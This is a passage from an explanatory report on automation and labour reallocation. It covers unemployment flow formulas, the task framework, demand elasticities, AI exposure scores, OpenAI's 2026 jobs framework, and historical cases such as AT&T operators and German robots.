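# How automation redistributes workers across occupations: slow adjustment and new steady states

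## Occupations, steady states and the path between them

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. Employers who automate usually need fewer workers in some occupations and more in others. The workforce adjusts as some people change occupation, others retire or stop looking for work, and young people train for different jobs than they would have chosen before. Economists call the movement of workers from shrinking to growing occupations reallocation, and it can take years or decades.

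In official statistics, an occupation is a category of jobs with similar tasks. Statisticians in the United States sort workers by their duties, not their job titles, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* on its classification system, so two people who both call themselves analysts can fall into different occupations. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as checking an invoice. Because an occupation is made up of many tasks, software can take over half of them without moving anyone out of the occupation in the statistics, provided employers still want as many people for the rest.

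An automation shock is a change in technology that alters how much labour employers want in each occupation. It is called a shock because it comes from outside the system under study, and it need not be sudden. Target demand is the number of jobs, filled or vacant, that employers want in an occupation at a given time after the shock. Actual employment adjusts towards this target at its own pace.

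If the target stops changing, employment may eventually reach a steady state. People still lose and find jobs, but flows in and out balance, so employment and unemployment in each occupation stay constant. The transition path is the sequence of employment, unemployment and wages between one steady state and the next. Equilibrium concerns choices rather than flows, and means that nobody wants to act differently given prices and expectations. People often use "equilibrium" and "steady state" interchangeably, which causes much confusion in the debate about automation.

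*AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that most theoretical frameworks compare the equilibrium before a technological change with the one after it. That comparison leaves out the transition, when unemployment, mismatched skills and slowly adjusting wages make changing jobs slow and costly.

### Employment as a stock

Employment in an occupation next month equals employment this month, minus separations (layoffs, resignations and retirements), plus hires. The occupational network model of del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, starts by applying this equation to every occupation.

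A hypothetical occupation with 100,000 workers, of whom 1.5% leave their jobs each month, needs 1,500 hires a month to stay the same size. If automation leads employers to cut hiring to 1,200 a month and hold it there, without extra layoffs, the occupation loses 300 workers in the first month. It then loses slightly fewer each month, because fewer workers remain to leave. Employment levels off at 80,000, where 1.5% is again 1,200. The first half of the decline takes 46 months, or nearly four years. Employers can speed up the decline by dismissing workers, but if they only cut hiring, the occupation can shrink no faster than its workers leave.

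### The unemployment formula

The same bookkeeping, applied to the whole labour force, gives a simple formula for unemployment. Suppose that everyone in the labour force is either employed or unemployed, and ignore people who enter or leave it. Let u be the unemployment rate, s the separation rate (the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs and become unemployed each month) and f the job-finding rate (the share of unemployed people who find work each month). The flow into unemployment is s(1 − u) and the flow out is fu. In a steady state the two are equal:

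s(1 − u) = fu, and therefore u = s / (s + f).

With a monthly separation rate s of 1.5% and job-finding rate f of 25%, the steady-state unemployment rate u is 0.015 / 0.265, or about 5.7%. In a labour force of 1,000 people, 943 have jobs and 57 are unemployed. About 14 of the 943 lose their jobs each month, and about 14 of the 57 find one.

The rates s and f also determine how quickly unemployment returns to that level after a disturbance. Outside the steady state, unemployment changes at the rate s(1 − u) − fu, which equals −(s + f)(u − u*), where u* is the steady-state rate. The gap between u and u* therefore shrinks at a rate of s + f, here 26.5% a month, and half of it closes in ln 2 / 0.265, or about 2.6 months. (If all moves happen once a month instead of continuously, the figure is 2.3 months.) If a recession pushed unemployment to 10% and s and f then returned to their usual values,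 unemployment would fall to 7.8% after 2.6 months and to about 5.8% after a year.

These rates are, if anything, slow. Shimer (2005), in *The Cyclicality of Hires, Separations, and Job-to-Job Transitions*, estimated that the average monthly chance of finding a job in the United States between 1948 and 2004 was 46%, and the chance of losing one was 3.5%. His method counts every exit from unemployment as finding a job, even when people give up looking, so direct measures of moves into work are lower. The textbook chapter *Frictional labor markets*, by Mukoyama and Şahin, uses similar values in an example where unemployment falls from 15% to 7.2% in six months.

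Shimer tested this crude formula by comparing the steady-state rate implied by each month's s and f with the unemployment rate the official survey then recorded. The correlation was almost 0.99, so aggregate unemployment in the United States was nearly always close to the steady state for that month's job-finding and separation rates.

The two-state formula omits people who leave the labour force, and this matters more in some months than in others. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force had shrunk by about 178,000 people that month and by a million over the year. An unemployed person who stops looking for work lowers the unemployment rate just as one who finds a job does, and the formula does not distinguish between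 them.

### Months for unemployment, decades for occupations

Shifts between occupations commonly take a decade or more, far longer than these few months. One estimate puts the time for reallocation at about 40 quarters. A poor job market alone can't explain the difference. Halving the job-finding rate to 12.5% raises steady-state unemployment to 10.7%, but half of any gap still closes in about five months. For that to take five years, s and f would have to add up to about 1.2% a month. That is less than the 1.5% assumed for s alone, so even a job-finding rate of zero would not make the two-state model that slow.

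So the slowness must come from something the formula leaves out. The obvious candidate is the differences between occupations, since the formula treats all jobs as interchangeable. An unemployed bookkeeper who finds work as a bookkeeper counts towards f as much as one who retrains as a nurse, though only the second changes the occupational mix. Unemployment can therefore stay at its steady state for months while employment falls in some occupations and rises in others. This makes a low unemployment rate weak evidence that reallocation has finished or even begun.

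Slow adoption is another possible explanation. Employers do not install a new technology all at once, so the target demand may itself keep changing for decades. In their simulations, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues spread automation over 30 years, with most of the change occurring within about 10, but this timing is an assumption about adoption and does not show how fast workers could move if they had to. Slow adoption is difficult to distinguish from slow adjustment by workers because both can produce similar gradual changes in employment. The distinction matters because, if workers are slow to adjust, faster automation leaves more of them stuck between occupations. The remaining questions are why occupations take so long to adjust when unemployment subsides within months, how the delay harms the workers affected, and where employment finally settles.

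### Matching and the Beveridge curve

The formula takes the job-finding rate as given. Economists explain this rate through matching, the process by which job seekers and vacancies find each other. They usually summarise it in a matching function, which gives the number of hires in a month from the numbers of unemployed people and vacancies. More of either produces more hires, and in the standard version doubling both doubles the hires. A worker's chance of finding a job then depends only on the number of vacancies per unemployed person, which economists call labour market tightness. With the values that Mukoyama and Şahin use, doubling the number of vacancies per job seeker raises the job-finding rate by only about a fifth. They describe the function as a "black box", since it stands in for everything that makes hiring difficult, from poor information to the wrong skills. This is a real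 limitation for studying automation, because a vacancy for an electrician adds to the national count but does little for a redundant payroll clerk.

Matching also explains the Beveridge curve, the usually negative relation between the unemployment rate and the vacancy rate. When vacancies are plentiful people find work quickly and unemployment is low; when they are scarce, the reverse. An ordinary recession moves the economy along the curve. If unemployment and vacancies rise together, the curve itself has moved outward, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Search Frictions* (2010), a survey of the theory written for that year's economics prize, gives two possible reasons: matching has become less efficient, or employers are destroying jobs at a higher rate, possibly because work is shifting faster between sectors. A large automation shock could plausibly do both. Reading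 the curve is harder than drawing it, however. It describes steady states, so an economy in mid-transition may lie off it for a while, and when the American curve moved outward after the financial crisis the Academy wrote that the reasons were not yet well understood. In October 2026 job openings stood at 4.6%, the highest rate since May 2024, as Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported, and unemployment was 4.1%. That is one point on the diagram, and it can't show by itself whether the curve has moved. (The monthly hiring rate of 3.4% and layoff rate of 1% in the same release are not the f and s of the formula. Both are shares of employment, and the hires include people who came straight from another job.)

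### Three meanings of "out of equilibrium"

Writers on automation often describe the labour market as "out of equilibrium" while it adjusts. They may mean any of three things, none of which implies another.

Often they mean only that employment is still falling in some occupations and rising in others, because the flows between them do not yet balance. This report describes such an economy as out of its steady state. That is a separate question from whether anyone is making a mistake or wants to act differently.

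A stronger claim is that wages are not clearing the market. If a minimum wage, a union agreement or an employer's own pay policy holds wages above the level at which the supply of workers equals the demand for them, some people who would work at the going wage can't find a job. During an automation shock, wages could also be too low in a growing occupation, where pay fails to rise and vacancies stay open. Unemployment caused by a wage that is stuck too high may stay constant for years, which makes it a steady state.

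The phrase can also refer to how people make decisions. In many economic models, workers and firms forecast the future correctly, at least on average, and choose the best action given that forecast. Alternatively, they may follow rules. A school leaver, for example, might pick a course because its graduates found jobs last year, without asking how many others are picking it for the same reason. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their network model out-of-equilibrium, and all three senses apply because it tracks stocks as they change, leaves out wage pressure, and has workers and employers follow simple rules.

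Search theory, which studies markets where buyers and sellers need time to find each other, shows how much these meanings can differ. In its standard model, firms post vacancies until another would not be worth its cost, and a worker and a firm that meet bargain over the wage. Everyone is doing the best they can, but the equilibrium still includes some unemployment because meetings take time, and no wage would eliminate it.

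An economy can also be in equilibrium while it moves from one steady state to another. Mukoyama and Şahin analyze a permanent, unexpected fall in productivity. Firms immediately cut vacancies enough to bring the number of vacancies per job seeker to its new long-run level. People lose and find jobs only gradually, so unemployment climbs month by month to its new steady state. The economy is in equilibrium along the whole path because all the firms and workers are choosing as well as they can, with correct expectations.

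A slow transition between occupations may be an equilibrium path. If retraining is expensive and a worker is 58, staying in a shrinking occupation until retirement can be a sensible choice, and many such choices add up to decades of adjustment. The outcome isn't necessarily good, however. The Academy's survey stresses that markets with search frictions are not in general efficient, because people who look for work ignore their effect on others. A displaced clerk who applies for every shop job in town improves her own chances but reduces those of other applicants, while making it easier for the shops to hire. Depending on which effect is larger, there can be too much searching or too little, so a policy could in principle improve on an equilibrium path.

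## How automation changes the demand for each occupation

A new technology affects an occupation through its tasks. Economists usually analyze this with the task framework, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) set it out at length in *Tasks at work*. One of their examples is the smartphone. The tasks include designing it, making the chips, assembling the parts, checking the quality, keeping the accounts and getting the phone to a shop. For each task, the employer uses a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A machine can replace a worker within a task, but more of one task is a poor substitute for another, since extra quality checks won't make up for a missing battery.

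### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

When a machine can do a task more cheaply than workers, workers lose that task. This is the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so customers buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that have not been automated. This is the productivity effect. Technology can also create tasks that nobody did before. Radiology became a major occupation because radiography improved, and smartphones with GPS led to ride-sharing and delivery work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute slower employment growth over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

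The full model solves for wages, because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work. Holding wages fixed instead turns its main equation into a rough rule for jobs, valid for small changes:

change in labour demanded ≈ change in output − share of tasks lost + share of tasks gained

If machines take 10% of a group's tasks and output rises by 4%, employers want about 6% less of that group's labour.

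How much output rises depends on how much money automation saves. Suppose a clerk checks an invoice for $2 and software does it for $1.90. The employer switches, the clerk loses the task, and the saving is 5%. If the software does it for $1.40, the clerk loses the same task, but the saving is 30%. If clerks earn a fifth of national income and lose a tenth of their tasks this way, the framework implies that productivity rises by 0.1% in the first case and by about 0.6% in the second. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so" automation. It is the worst kind for workers because it displaces them without making anything much cheaper.

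Acemoglu and colleagues tested the framework on 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. Groups that lost an extra 10% of their tasks to automation worked 8.2% fewer hours per person relative to other groups, and their relative wages also fell. An extra 10% of new tasks was associated with 26% more hours. This is decent evidence that both automation and new tasks matter, but comparing groups leaves out any effect automation had on all workers. The estimates also can't be applied to bookkeepers or nurses, because the groups are defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace rather than occupation.

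Tools that help workers do their existing tasks may also reduce demand for those workers. A better drill lets workers drill faster, and if nobody needs more holes, employers need fewer drillers. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues object to "augmenting" as a catch-all label for technology that people work with.

### When cheaper output means more jobs

Automation's effect on employment depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose software cuts the labour needed per unit of output by 30%, and the price falls by 20%. Employment is labour per unit times the number of units sold. With a constant elasticity ε, sales are multiplied by 0.8^(−ε), so employment is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.8^(−ε).

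- With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 12% and employment falls by 22% (0.7 × 1.118 = 0.783).
- With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 56% and employment rises by 9% (0.7 × 1.563 = 1.094).
- Employment stays the same when ε = ln(1/0.7) / ln(1/0.8), or about 1.6.

The same software can shrink one occupation and enlarge another, even if it saves the same amount of labour in both. A company needs one payslip per employee per month, however cheap payslips become. But many families who would like a tutor can't afford one, so more of them could hire one if tutoring became cheaper.

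Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, puts the break-even elasticity at 1 because he assumes competitive markets in which the price falls in proportion to labour per unit. In the example the price falls by less, perhaps because labour is only part of the cost or because the firm keeps some of the saving. If the price fell by only 10%, the break-even elasticity would be 3.4. It is higher still for an occupation that makes up a small share of the product's cost. If clerks account for 5% of a hospital's costs, needing 30% fewer of them lowers the cost of care by 1.5%, and the elasticity would have to be about 24 to save their jobs. Demand for the final product does little to protect such workers, who have to rely on new tasks or on employers wanting more clerical work per patient.

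Elasticities also change over time. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen argues that people buy cloth for its most valuable uses first. When cloth is expensive, they own one set of clothes, and a lower price brings in new buyers and new uses, such as curtains. Once most of those wants are met, a further price cut sells little extra cloth, and automation starts to reduce employment. He finds that employment rose and fell in the same way in steel and cars, and concludes that current technologies may make some industries decline and others grow. His model covers technology that makes workers more productive, but not machines that take over an occupation's work completely. In that case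 labour per unit is zero, so extra demand creates no jobs in the occupation.

### How researchers score occupations

To apply these ideas to hundreds of occupations, researchers need a number for each one. Most use exposure, a score for the extent to which current technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. They usually start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks of about 900 occupations.

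Frey and Osborne published the best-known early automation scores in 2017. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, they asked machine-learning experts to label a selection of occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier to extend the labels to other occupations. Telemarketers and tax preparers scored 0.99, which means the classifier was 99% confident that they belonged with the occupations the experts called automatable within about two decades, not that 99% of the jobs will disappear. The scores are now mostly of historical interest, although simulations with the occupational network model use them. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social skills as barriers to automation, and language models have since overcome part of those barriers.

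In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assessed tasks rather than whole occupations. They asked people familiar with the work how far machine learning could do each task, then averaged the answers for each occupation, weighting tasks by their importance to it. Concierges and mechanical drafters rank at the top of the resulting measure, "suitability for machine learning", but broad occupational categories all have similar averages.

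Most recent work uses scores that Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI researchers, released in 2023. People and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, 0.5 if extra software or image recognition would also be needed, and 0 otherwise. An occupation whose workers spend 40% of their time on tasks scoring 1, 40% on tasks scoring 0.5 and 20% on tasks scoring 0 gets 0.6.

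The weight of a half is a convention, and the number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the same GPT-4 judgments to recalculate how many Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5. The total is 5.5 million with a weight of zero, 36.2 million with a half, and 74.1 million with one. They also built new scores by giving seven newer models news articles, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions, then weighting the models' answers to fit records of actual use. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

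Changing which language model scores the occupations matters about as much. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, describes a replication of the 2023 method by Yin and colleagues with three newer language models. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. Rankings are more consistent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which introduces a measure based on what AI can learn through reinforcement, reports that three models ranked occupations very similarly. It therefore seems reasonable to trust these scores when they rank paralegals as more exposed than roofers, but to ignore any headline about how many million workers are exposed.

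Records of actual use can, in principle, measure exposure without relying on anyone's opinion. Massenkoff and McCrory matched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to O*NET tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people handed over than to tasks on which they worked with Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses Anthropic's data to calculate an average exposure of 14.5% per occupation, with a range from 5% to 62%. But data from one platform leave out people who use other tools, such as lawyers with specialist legal software. Mouchel and colleagues also point out that Massenkoff and McCrory count a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had scored it at least a half. The measure therefore cannot correct a score of zero for a task that is in fact exposed.

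### Why exposure is not a forecast of job loss

All of these exposure scores concern what machines can do, or are doing, to existing tasks, so at best they cover the displacement effect. They leave out prices, customers and new tasks. The two occupations in the worked example could therefore have identical scores, even though one loses 22% of its jobs and the other gains 9%.

In their review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the related criticism that exposure measures take the present way of working as given, although employers often reorganize work around a new technology and some tasks vanish. The measures also leave out wages, the cost of adoption, and whether law or custom would allow it. Most are based on expert opinion or language model output, and a language model may just repeat the prevailing view in its training data. Researchers also disagree on what a high score means for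 workers, who might need retraining, lose their jobs or get a raise.

Different scores rank different occupations as most exposed. In the review's comparison, Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with median wages, so low-paid occupations look most at risk, while the scores from Eloundou and colleagues have a correlation of +0.42. Some of this difference reflects a real change in technology, from routine automation to language models. But Frank and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues summarize, compared a decade of scores and found that no single one predicted unemployment risk well. Several scores combined did better, explaining about 30% of the variation between occupations.

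### OpenAI's framework

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI in April 2026, sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI can do a meaningful share of the work, whether a person is still central to it, and whether lower costs would raise demand enough to absorb the productivity gain. Existing use of AI for these tasks serves as a check. OpenAI sells the technology, supplied the usage data from ChatGPT, and used its own models to rate both the need for a person and the elasticity of demand.

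| Group | Share of jobs | Reason | Exposure in theory | Exposure in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, weak need for a person, too little extra demand | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, demand may grow enough | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear direction yet | 27.4% | 6.4% |

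OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives data-entry clerks and telemarketers as examples of the highest-risk group, lawyers and accountants as jobs that will reorganize, tutors as jobs that could grow, and electricians as jobs with less immediate change. An occupation that reorganizes can still lose jobs. A court may require a human lawyer, but if each lawyer handles twice as many cases and clients don't bring many more, law firms need fewer lawyers.

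Considering demand as well as exposure is a clear improvement, but the elasticity estimates are weak. GPT-5.4 estimated how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. Richmond calls the answers largely consistent with published estimates, but the model put teachers between −0.3 and −0.45, against −0.72 in a study of Wisconsin. (Economists often write elasticities with a minus sign because purchases rise as prices fall.) The estimates are plotted on a scale that stops at 1.8, so few occupations could clear the break-even of 1.6 in the example above. The size of the growing group must depend heavily on how much of the saving reaches customers. The examples are also a little inconsistent. OpenAI's web page lists software developers among the jobs that will reorganize, but the report rates demand for their work among the most elastic,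 which points towards growth under the report's own rule.

Richmond treats the usage data as validation because ChatGPT use is about three times as high in the riskiest jobs as in those under less immediate pressure. But the table shows almost the same use in jobs that are expected to grow, 22.7% against 23.8% in the riskiest jobs. Usage follows exposure and is little help in predicting whether employment will rise or fall. Unemployment rates don't settle the question either, since between early 2024 and early 2026 they rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change.

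The framework therefore addresses some of the objections in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues but is open to others. It includes demand and legal barriers, but relies on a language model's opinion of them. Richmond acknowledges much of this, describing the categories as a map of where pressure may emerge and "not job-loss forecasts". Richmond also acknowledges that the report does not fully capture spillovers between occupations. An electrician's job may be safe from language models and still attract thousands of displaced clerks, but none of the scores for electricians would show this.

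## How occupations shrank in earlier waves of automation

In past waves of automation, employers shrank occupations both by dismissing workers and by not replacing those who left. Either method can eliminate the same number of jobs, but dismissals hurt people who have spent years in the work, while a hiring freeze hurts people who have not started yet.

### Shrinking without layoffs

The hires and separations introduced earlier can be broken down by where people come from and where they go. Over any period,

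change in employment = (new entrants + hires from unemployment + switchers in) − (exits from the labour force + switchers out + moves into unemployment)

New entrants here are people who were neither working nor looking for work, such as school leavers. Exits from the labour force include retirement. Most layoffs count as moves into unemployment, although a dismissed worker may retire or go straight into another occupation. The identity is true by definition, so it can't explain why an occupation shrank, but it does narrow the possibilities. If employment starts to fall and no more people are leaving than before, fewer must be arriving.

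A hypothetical occupation has 1,000 workers. Each year 30 retire, 70 move to other occupations, and employers hire 100 replacements. If employers stop hiring but dismiss nobody, the workforce shrinks by 10% a year, to 900 after one year, 810 after two, and half its original size after 6.6 years. If other occupations have no openings, only the 3% who retire each year leave, and the workforce takes 23 years to halve.

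| Share leaving each year | Time to lose half, with no hiring | Time to lose 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 53 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 40% | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |

These times are probably too short, because the people most inclined to leave go first, after which the departure rate drops, and because few employers can stop hiring entirely. The 40% in the last row is the upper end of the yearly turnover that internal memos at the American telephone company AT&T reported for its operators around 1930.

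### The telephone operators

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones and mechanical switching equipment let callers connect local calls themselves. AT&T, then the country's largest employer of women, began to adopt the equipment in the late 1910s. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) traced what happened to the women who had these jobs and to those who would have taken them later.

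Because AT&T converted its network one city at a time, they could compare cities before and after the switch to dial service, using censuses from 1910 to 1940. They dated each city's first "cutover" from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Their main sample has about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940, usually all at once. The timing depended mostly on population, but it was partly haphazard. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect only differences between thriving and struggling towns.

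High turnover protects incumbent workers only if the work also declines gradually. After AT&T switched a city to dial telephones, the number of young operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Annual turnover of 40% would in theory have let AT&T shed that many in two or three years without dismissing anyone, and preparing an exchange took about that long. But callers needed operators until the day of the switch, which took a few minutes.

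Women often changed their names at marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross followed them by matching census records to family trees on a genealogy website. They compared operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, in cities with and without a cutover. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. The gap is small partly because most operators left the job within ten years anyway. Operators over 25, who were the most likely to have stayed and had the most to lose, were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those from switched cities were in occupations that paid about 5% less. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries, many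 of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

The next cohorts did better. Cutovers removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of the young, white, American-born women in a city, the group AT&T mostly recruited from. Yet that group's employment rate barely changed, rising 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the data can't quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell 1.5 points, while the share in restaurant work rose 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work rose 0.5. The youngest women more often ended up in restaurants, which paid less.

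Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They interpret this as new work that employers created once young women became easier to hire, much like the reinstatement effect in the task framework. A fall in wages could also have produced the extra jobs. They found no sign of one, but their wage data are too sparse to rule out a change of 10% in either direction. The adjustment depended on the state of the economy. In cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a cutover.

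### Routine jobs and the people who never arrived

The decline of routine jobs in the United States was much slower and broader. A routine job consists mostly of tasks that follow well-defined procedures. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) linked people's monthly records in the official household survey from 1976 to 2012. They assigned each person to one of ten categories each month, such as employed in a routine manual job, unemployed after an office job, or out of the labour force, and calculated the rate at which people moved between each pair of categories.

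The share of people aged 16 to 75 in routine jobs fell by a quarter, from a peak of 36.1% to 27.0%. Because the population was growing, the number of routine jobs fell by much less. To find out which flows mattered, Cortes and colleagues recalculated routine employment with one set of flow rates held at its level before the decline and the others changing as they did in reality. If routine employment then falls by less, the change in the rates they held fixed accounts for the difference.

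They found that three changes account for nearly two-thirds of the decline:

- Unemployed people became less likely to find a routine job. Freezing these rates removes 17% of the decline up to 2007 and 37% of the decline up to the end of 2012. About half of this effect comes from people who had lost a routine job and no longer got back into one.
- People outside the labour force became less likely to take a routine job. For routine manual work, freezing this rate removes about 9% of the decline up to 2007 and 18% up to 2012.
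- Routine workers became more likely to leave the labour force, which mattered mainly before 2007.

A column on the economics site VoxEU reports that changes in the rate at which workers quit or were dismissed explain very little of the decline in routine employment. Employers laid off routine workers throughout the period, as they do in every occupation, but they had previously hired enough people to replace them. Much of the decline came in recessions. The main estimates leave out people who moved directly from one occupation to another, because before 1994 the survey recorded many such moves that never happened. Switching may therefore account for some of the remaining third of the decline.

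Changes in the make-up of the population, such as ageing and better education, explain at most 30% of the decline in routine manual work and under 10% of the decline in routine office and sales work. Most of the decline came from people behaving differently from similar people a generation earlier, and young people contributed most. Gschwendt's *Routine job dynamics in the Swiss labor market* attributes almost the entire decline in Switzerland from 1992 to 2018 to lower inflows into routine jobs.

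The people who no longer took routine jobs fared worse than the young women in the telephone towns. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, traces most of the decline in routine jobs to a small set of demographic groups. The same groups account for a substantial part of the growth in low-wage manual work and in the number of people without a job.

It is less clear how much automation contributed to these shifts. In Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu's model of the labour market, better automation technology produced only a relatively small part of them. Offshoring is another possible cause. The categories are also crude, because "routine manual" includes construction workers and drivers, whom machines had hardly begun to replace by 2012. These studies are therefore weaker evidence on the effects of automation than on how a large group of occupations shrinks, for which they are good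 evidence.

### Shrinking occupations grow older

David Autor and David Dorn argued in 2009 that if employers mostly stop hiring into an occupation, the average age of its workers should rise. Occupations usually grow by hiring young people and shrink by hiring fewer of them, so age structure roughly indicates where opportunities are disappearing.

In 1930 the telephone industry employed about 182,000 operators, more than ever before, because the network had grown faster than AT&T could automate it. By 1940 there were 153,000. The census shares that Feigenbaum and Gross report imply that the number of young, white, American-born women among them fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of older white, American-born women rose from about 60,000 to 92,000. Total employment of operators therefore fell by only 16%, while the number of young women in this group fell by about 61%.

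However, age is an imperfect signal. The remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, was harder and needed experienced operators, so the occupation would have aged somewhat even if AT&T had cut young and old workers in equal proportion.

### Robots in German manufacturing

Germany installed far more industrial robots per worker than the United States, and its social security records follow people from job to job. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, compared 402 local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. They did not know how many robots each place had, so they estimated the number from its mix of industries. A district that built cars in 1994 counts as highly exposed to robots, because car makers later bought the most. German industries might have bought robots because they were booming, so Dauth and colleagues isolated the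 part of the increase in robots that purchases in seven other European countries could predict.

Places more exposed to robots lost about 1.7 manufacturing jobs for each robot and gained a similar number in services. Dauth and colleagues then split the manufacturing loss by where the workers of 2014 had been in 1994. The table gives the effect of one additional robot per 1,000 workers, in percentage points of 1994 manufacturing employment.

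| Where the manufacturing workers of 2014 were in 1994 | Effect |
|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 |
| At another manufacturing plant | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| In another sector | −0.05 |
| In another region | 0.00 |
| Not employed | −0.09 |
| Total | −0.47 |

The first row is surprising because it means robots made people more likely to stay at their plant. Fewer manufacturing workers moved to other plants, and the two effects nearly cancel out. People who were already in local manufacturing in 1994 account for only about a sixth of the loss. Over half comes from young people who entered the labour market later and did not go into manufacturing. Many of them started in services instead, and in exposed regions more young people went to university and fewer did apprenticeships. The estimates are rather imprecise. The effects on workers who stayed or changed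 plants are statistically significant by the stricter of Dauth and colleagues' two tests, but the total and the effect on young entrants are not.

Three-quarters of the additional people who stayed at their plant were working in a different occupation there in 2014, typically one with less routine work and higher pay. They count as switchers out in the accounting identity, even though they never changed employer. Those who had to leave their plant generally earned less afterwards.

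German institutions probably helped. In regions with above-median union membership, the effect on staying was twice as large as elsewhere, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. The estimated loss of young entrants was also smaller in the more unionized regions (0.13 points against 0.42), which suggests that unions did not protect existing workers at the expense of the young, but the estimates are too noisy to settle the matter. Dauth and colleagues warn that these regions may also differ in other ways.

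### Faster or broader automation

In all these cases employers took on fewer newcomers, and young people bore much of the change. Existing workers fared better in some cases than in others. German manufacturers had two decades to move people to other work, while a telephone exchange could lose most of its work in an afternoon.

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers cut jobs slowly enough. Suppose that 10% of its workers leave each year and employers come to want 30% fewer. If they spread the cut evenly over ten years, employment has to fall by 3.5% a year, which they can achieve by hiring about a third fewer people than usual. If they make the cut in one year, a complete hiring freeze covers only 10 of the 30 percentage points, and they must dismiss a fifth of the workforce. A technology that spread several times faster than industrial robots could therefore shift much of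 the harm from people who would have entered the occupation to those already in it, even if it eliminated no more jobs in the end.

Automation that reduces demand in many occupations at once creates a different problem. Attrition depends partly on workers moving to other occupations, which accounted for 70 of the 100 yearly departures in the example of 1,000 workers. When there are fewer openings elsewhere, fewer workers can leave, so natural turnover falls just when employers need it most. Young women could become typists instead of operators because offices were hiring, but a technology that did both jobs would have removed that option. The results from the cities worst hit by the Depression suggest what can happen when there is little demand elsewhere.

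It is also hard to generalize from the telephone and robot studies. Both compare places that automated more with places that automated less, so they don't measure any effect on the country as a whole. Some displaced operators moved away from cities that had automated, which would have helped them much less if every city had automated in the same year.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that telephone operators faced an unusually abrupt change, and that most jobs now under threat will disappear more slowly. The telephone case can support either side of this forecast. Each cutover was sudden, but the Bell system did not finish converting its network until 1978, although inventors had developed the technology by the early 1890s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay largely to the links between call switching and nearly everything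 else AT&T did. Software spreads without new wiring or a dial on every telephone, but an employer may still have to rearrange the work around it.

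## What displaced workers lose

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer cut it. Unemployment figures count these workers only while they are looking for work, but much of their loss comes later, in jobs that pay less. To measure that loss, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have earned if they had not been displaced.

### How economists measure the loss

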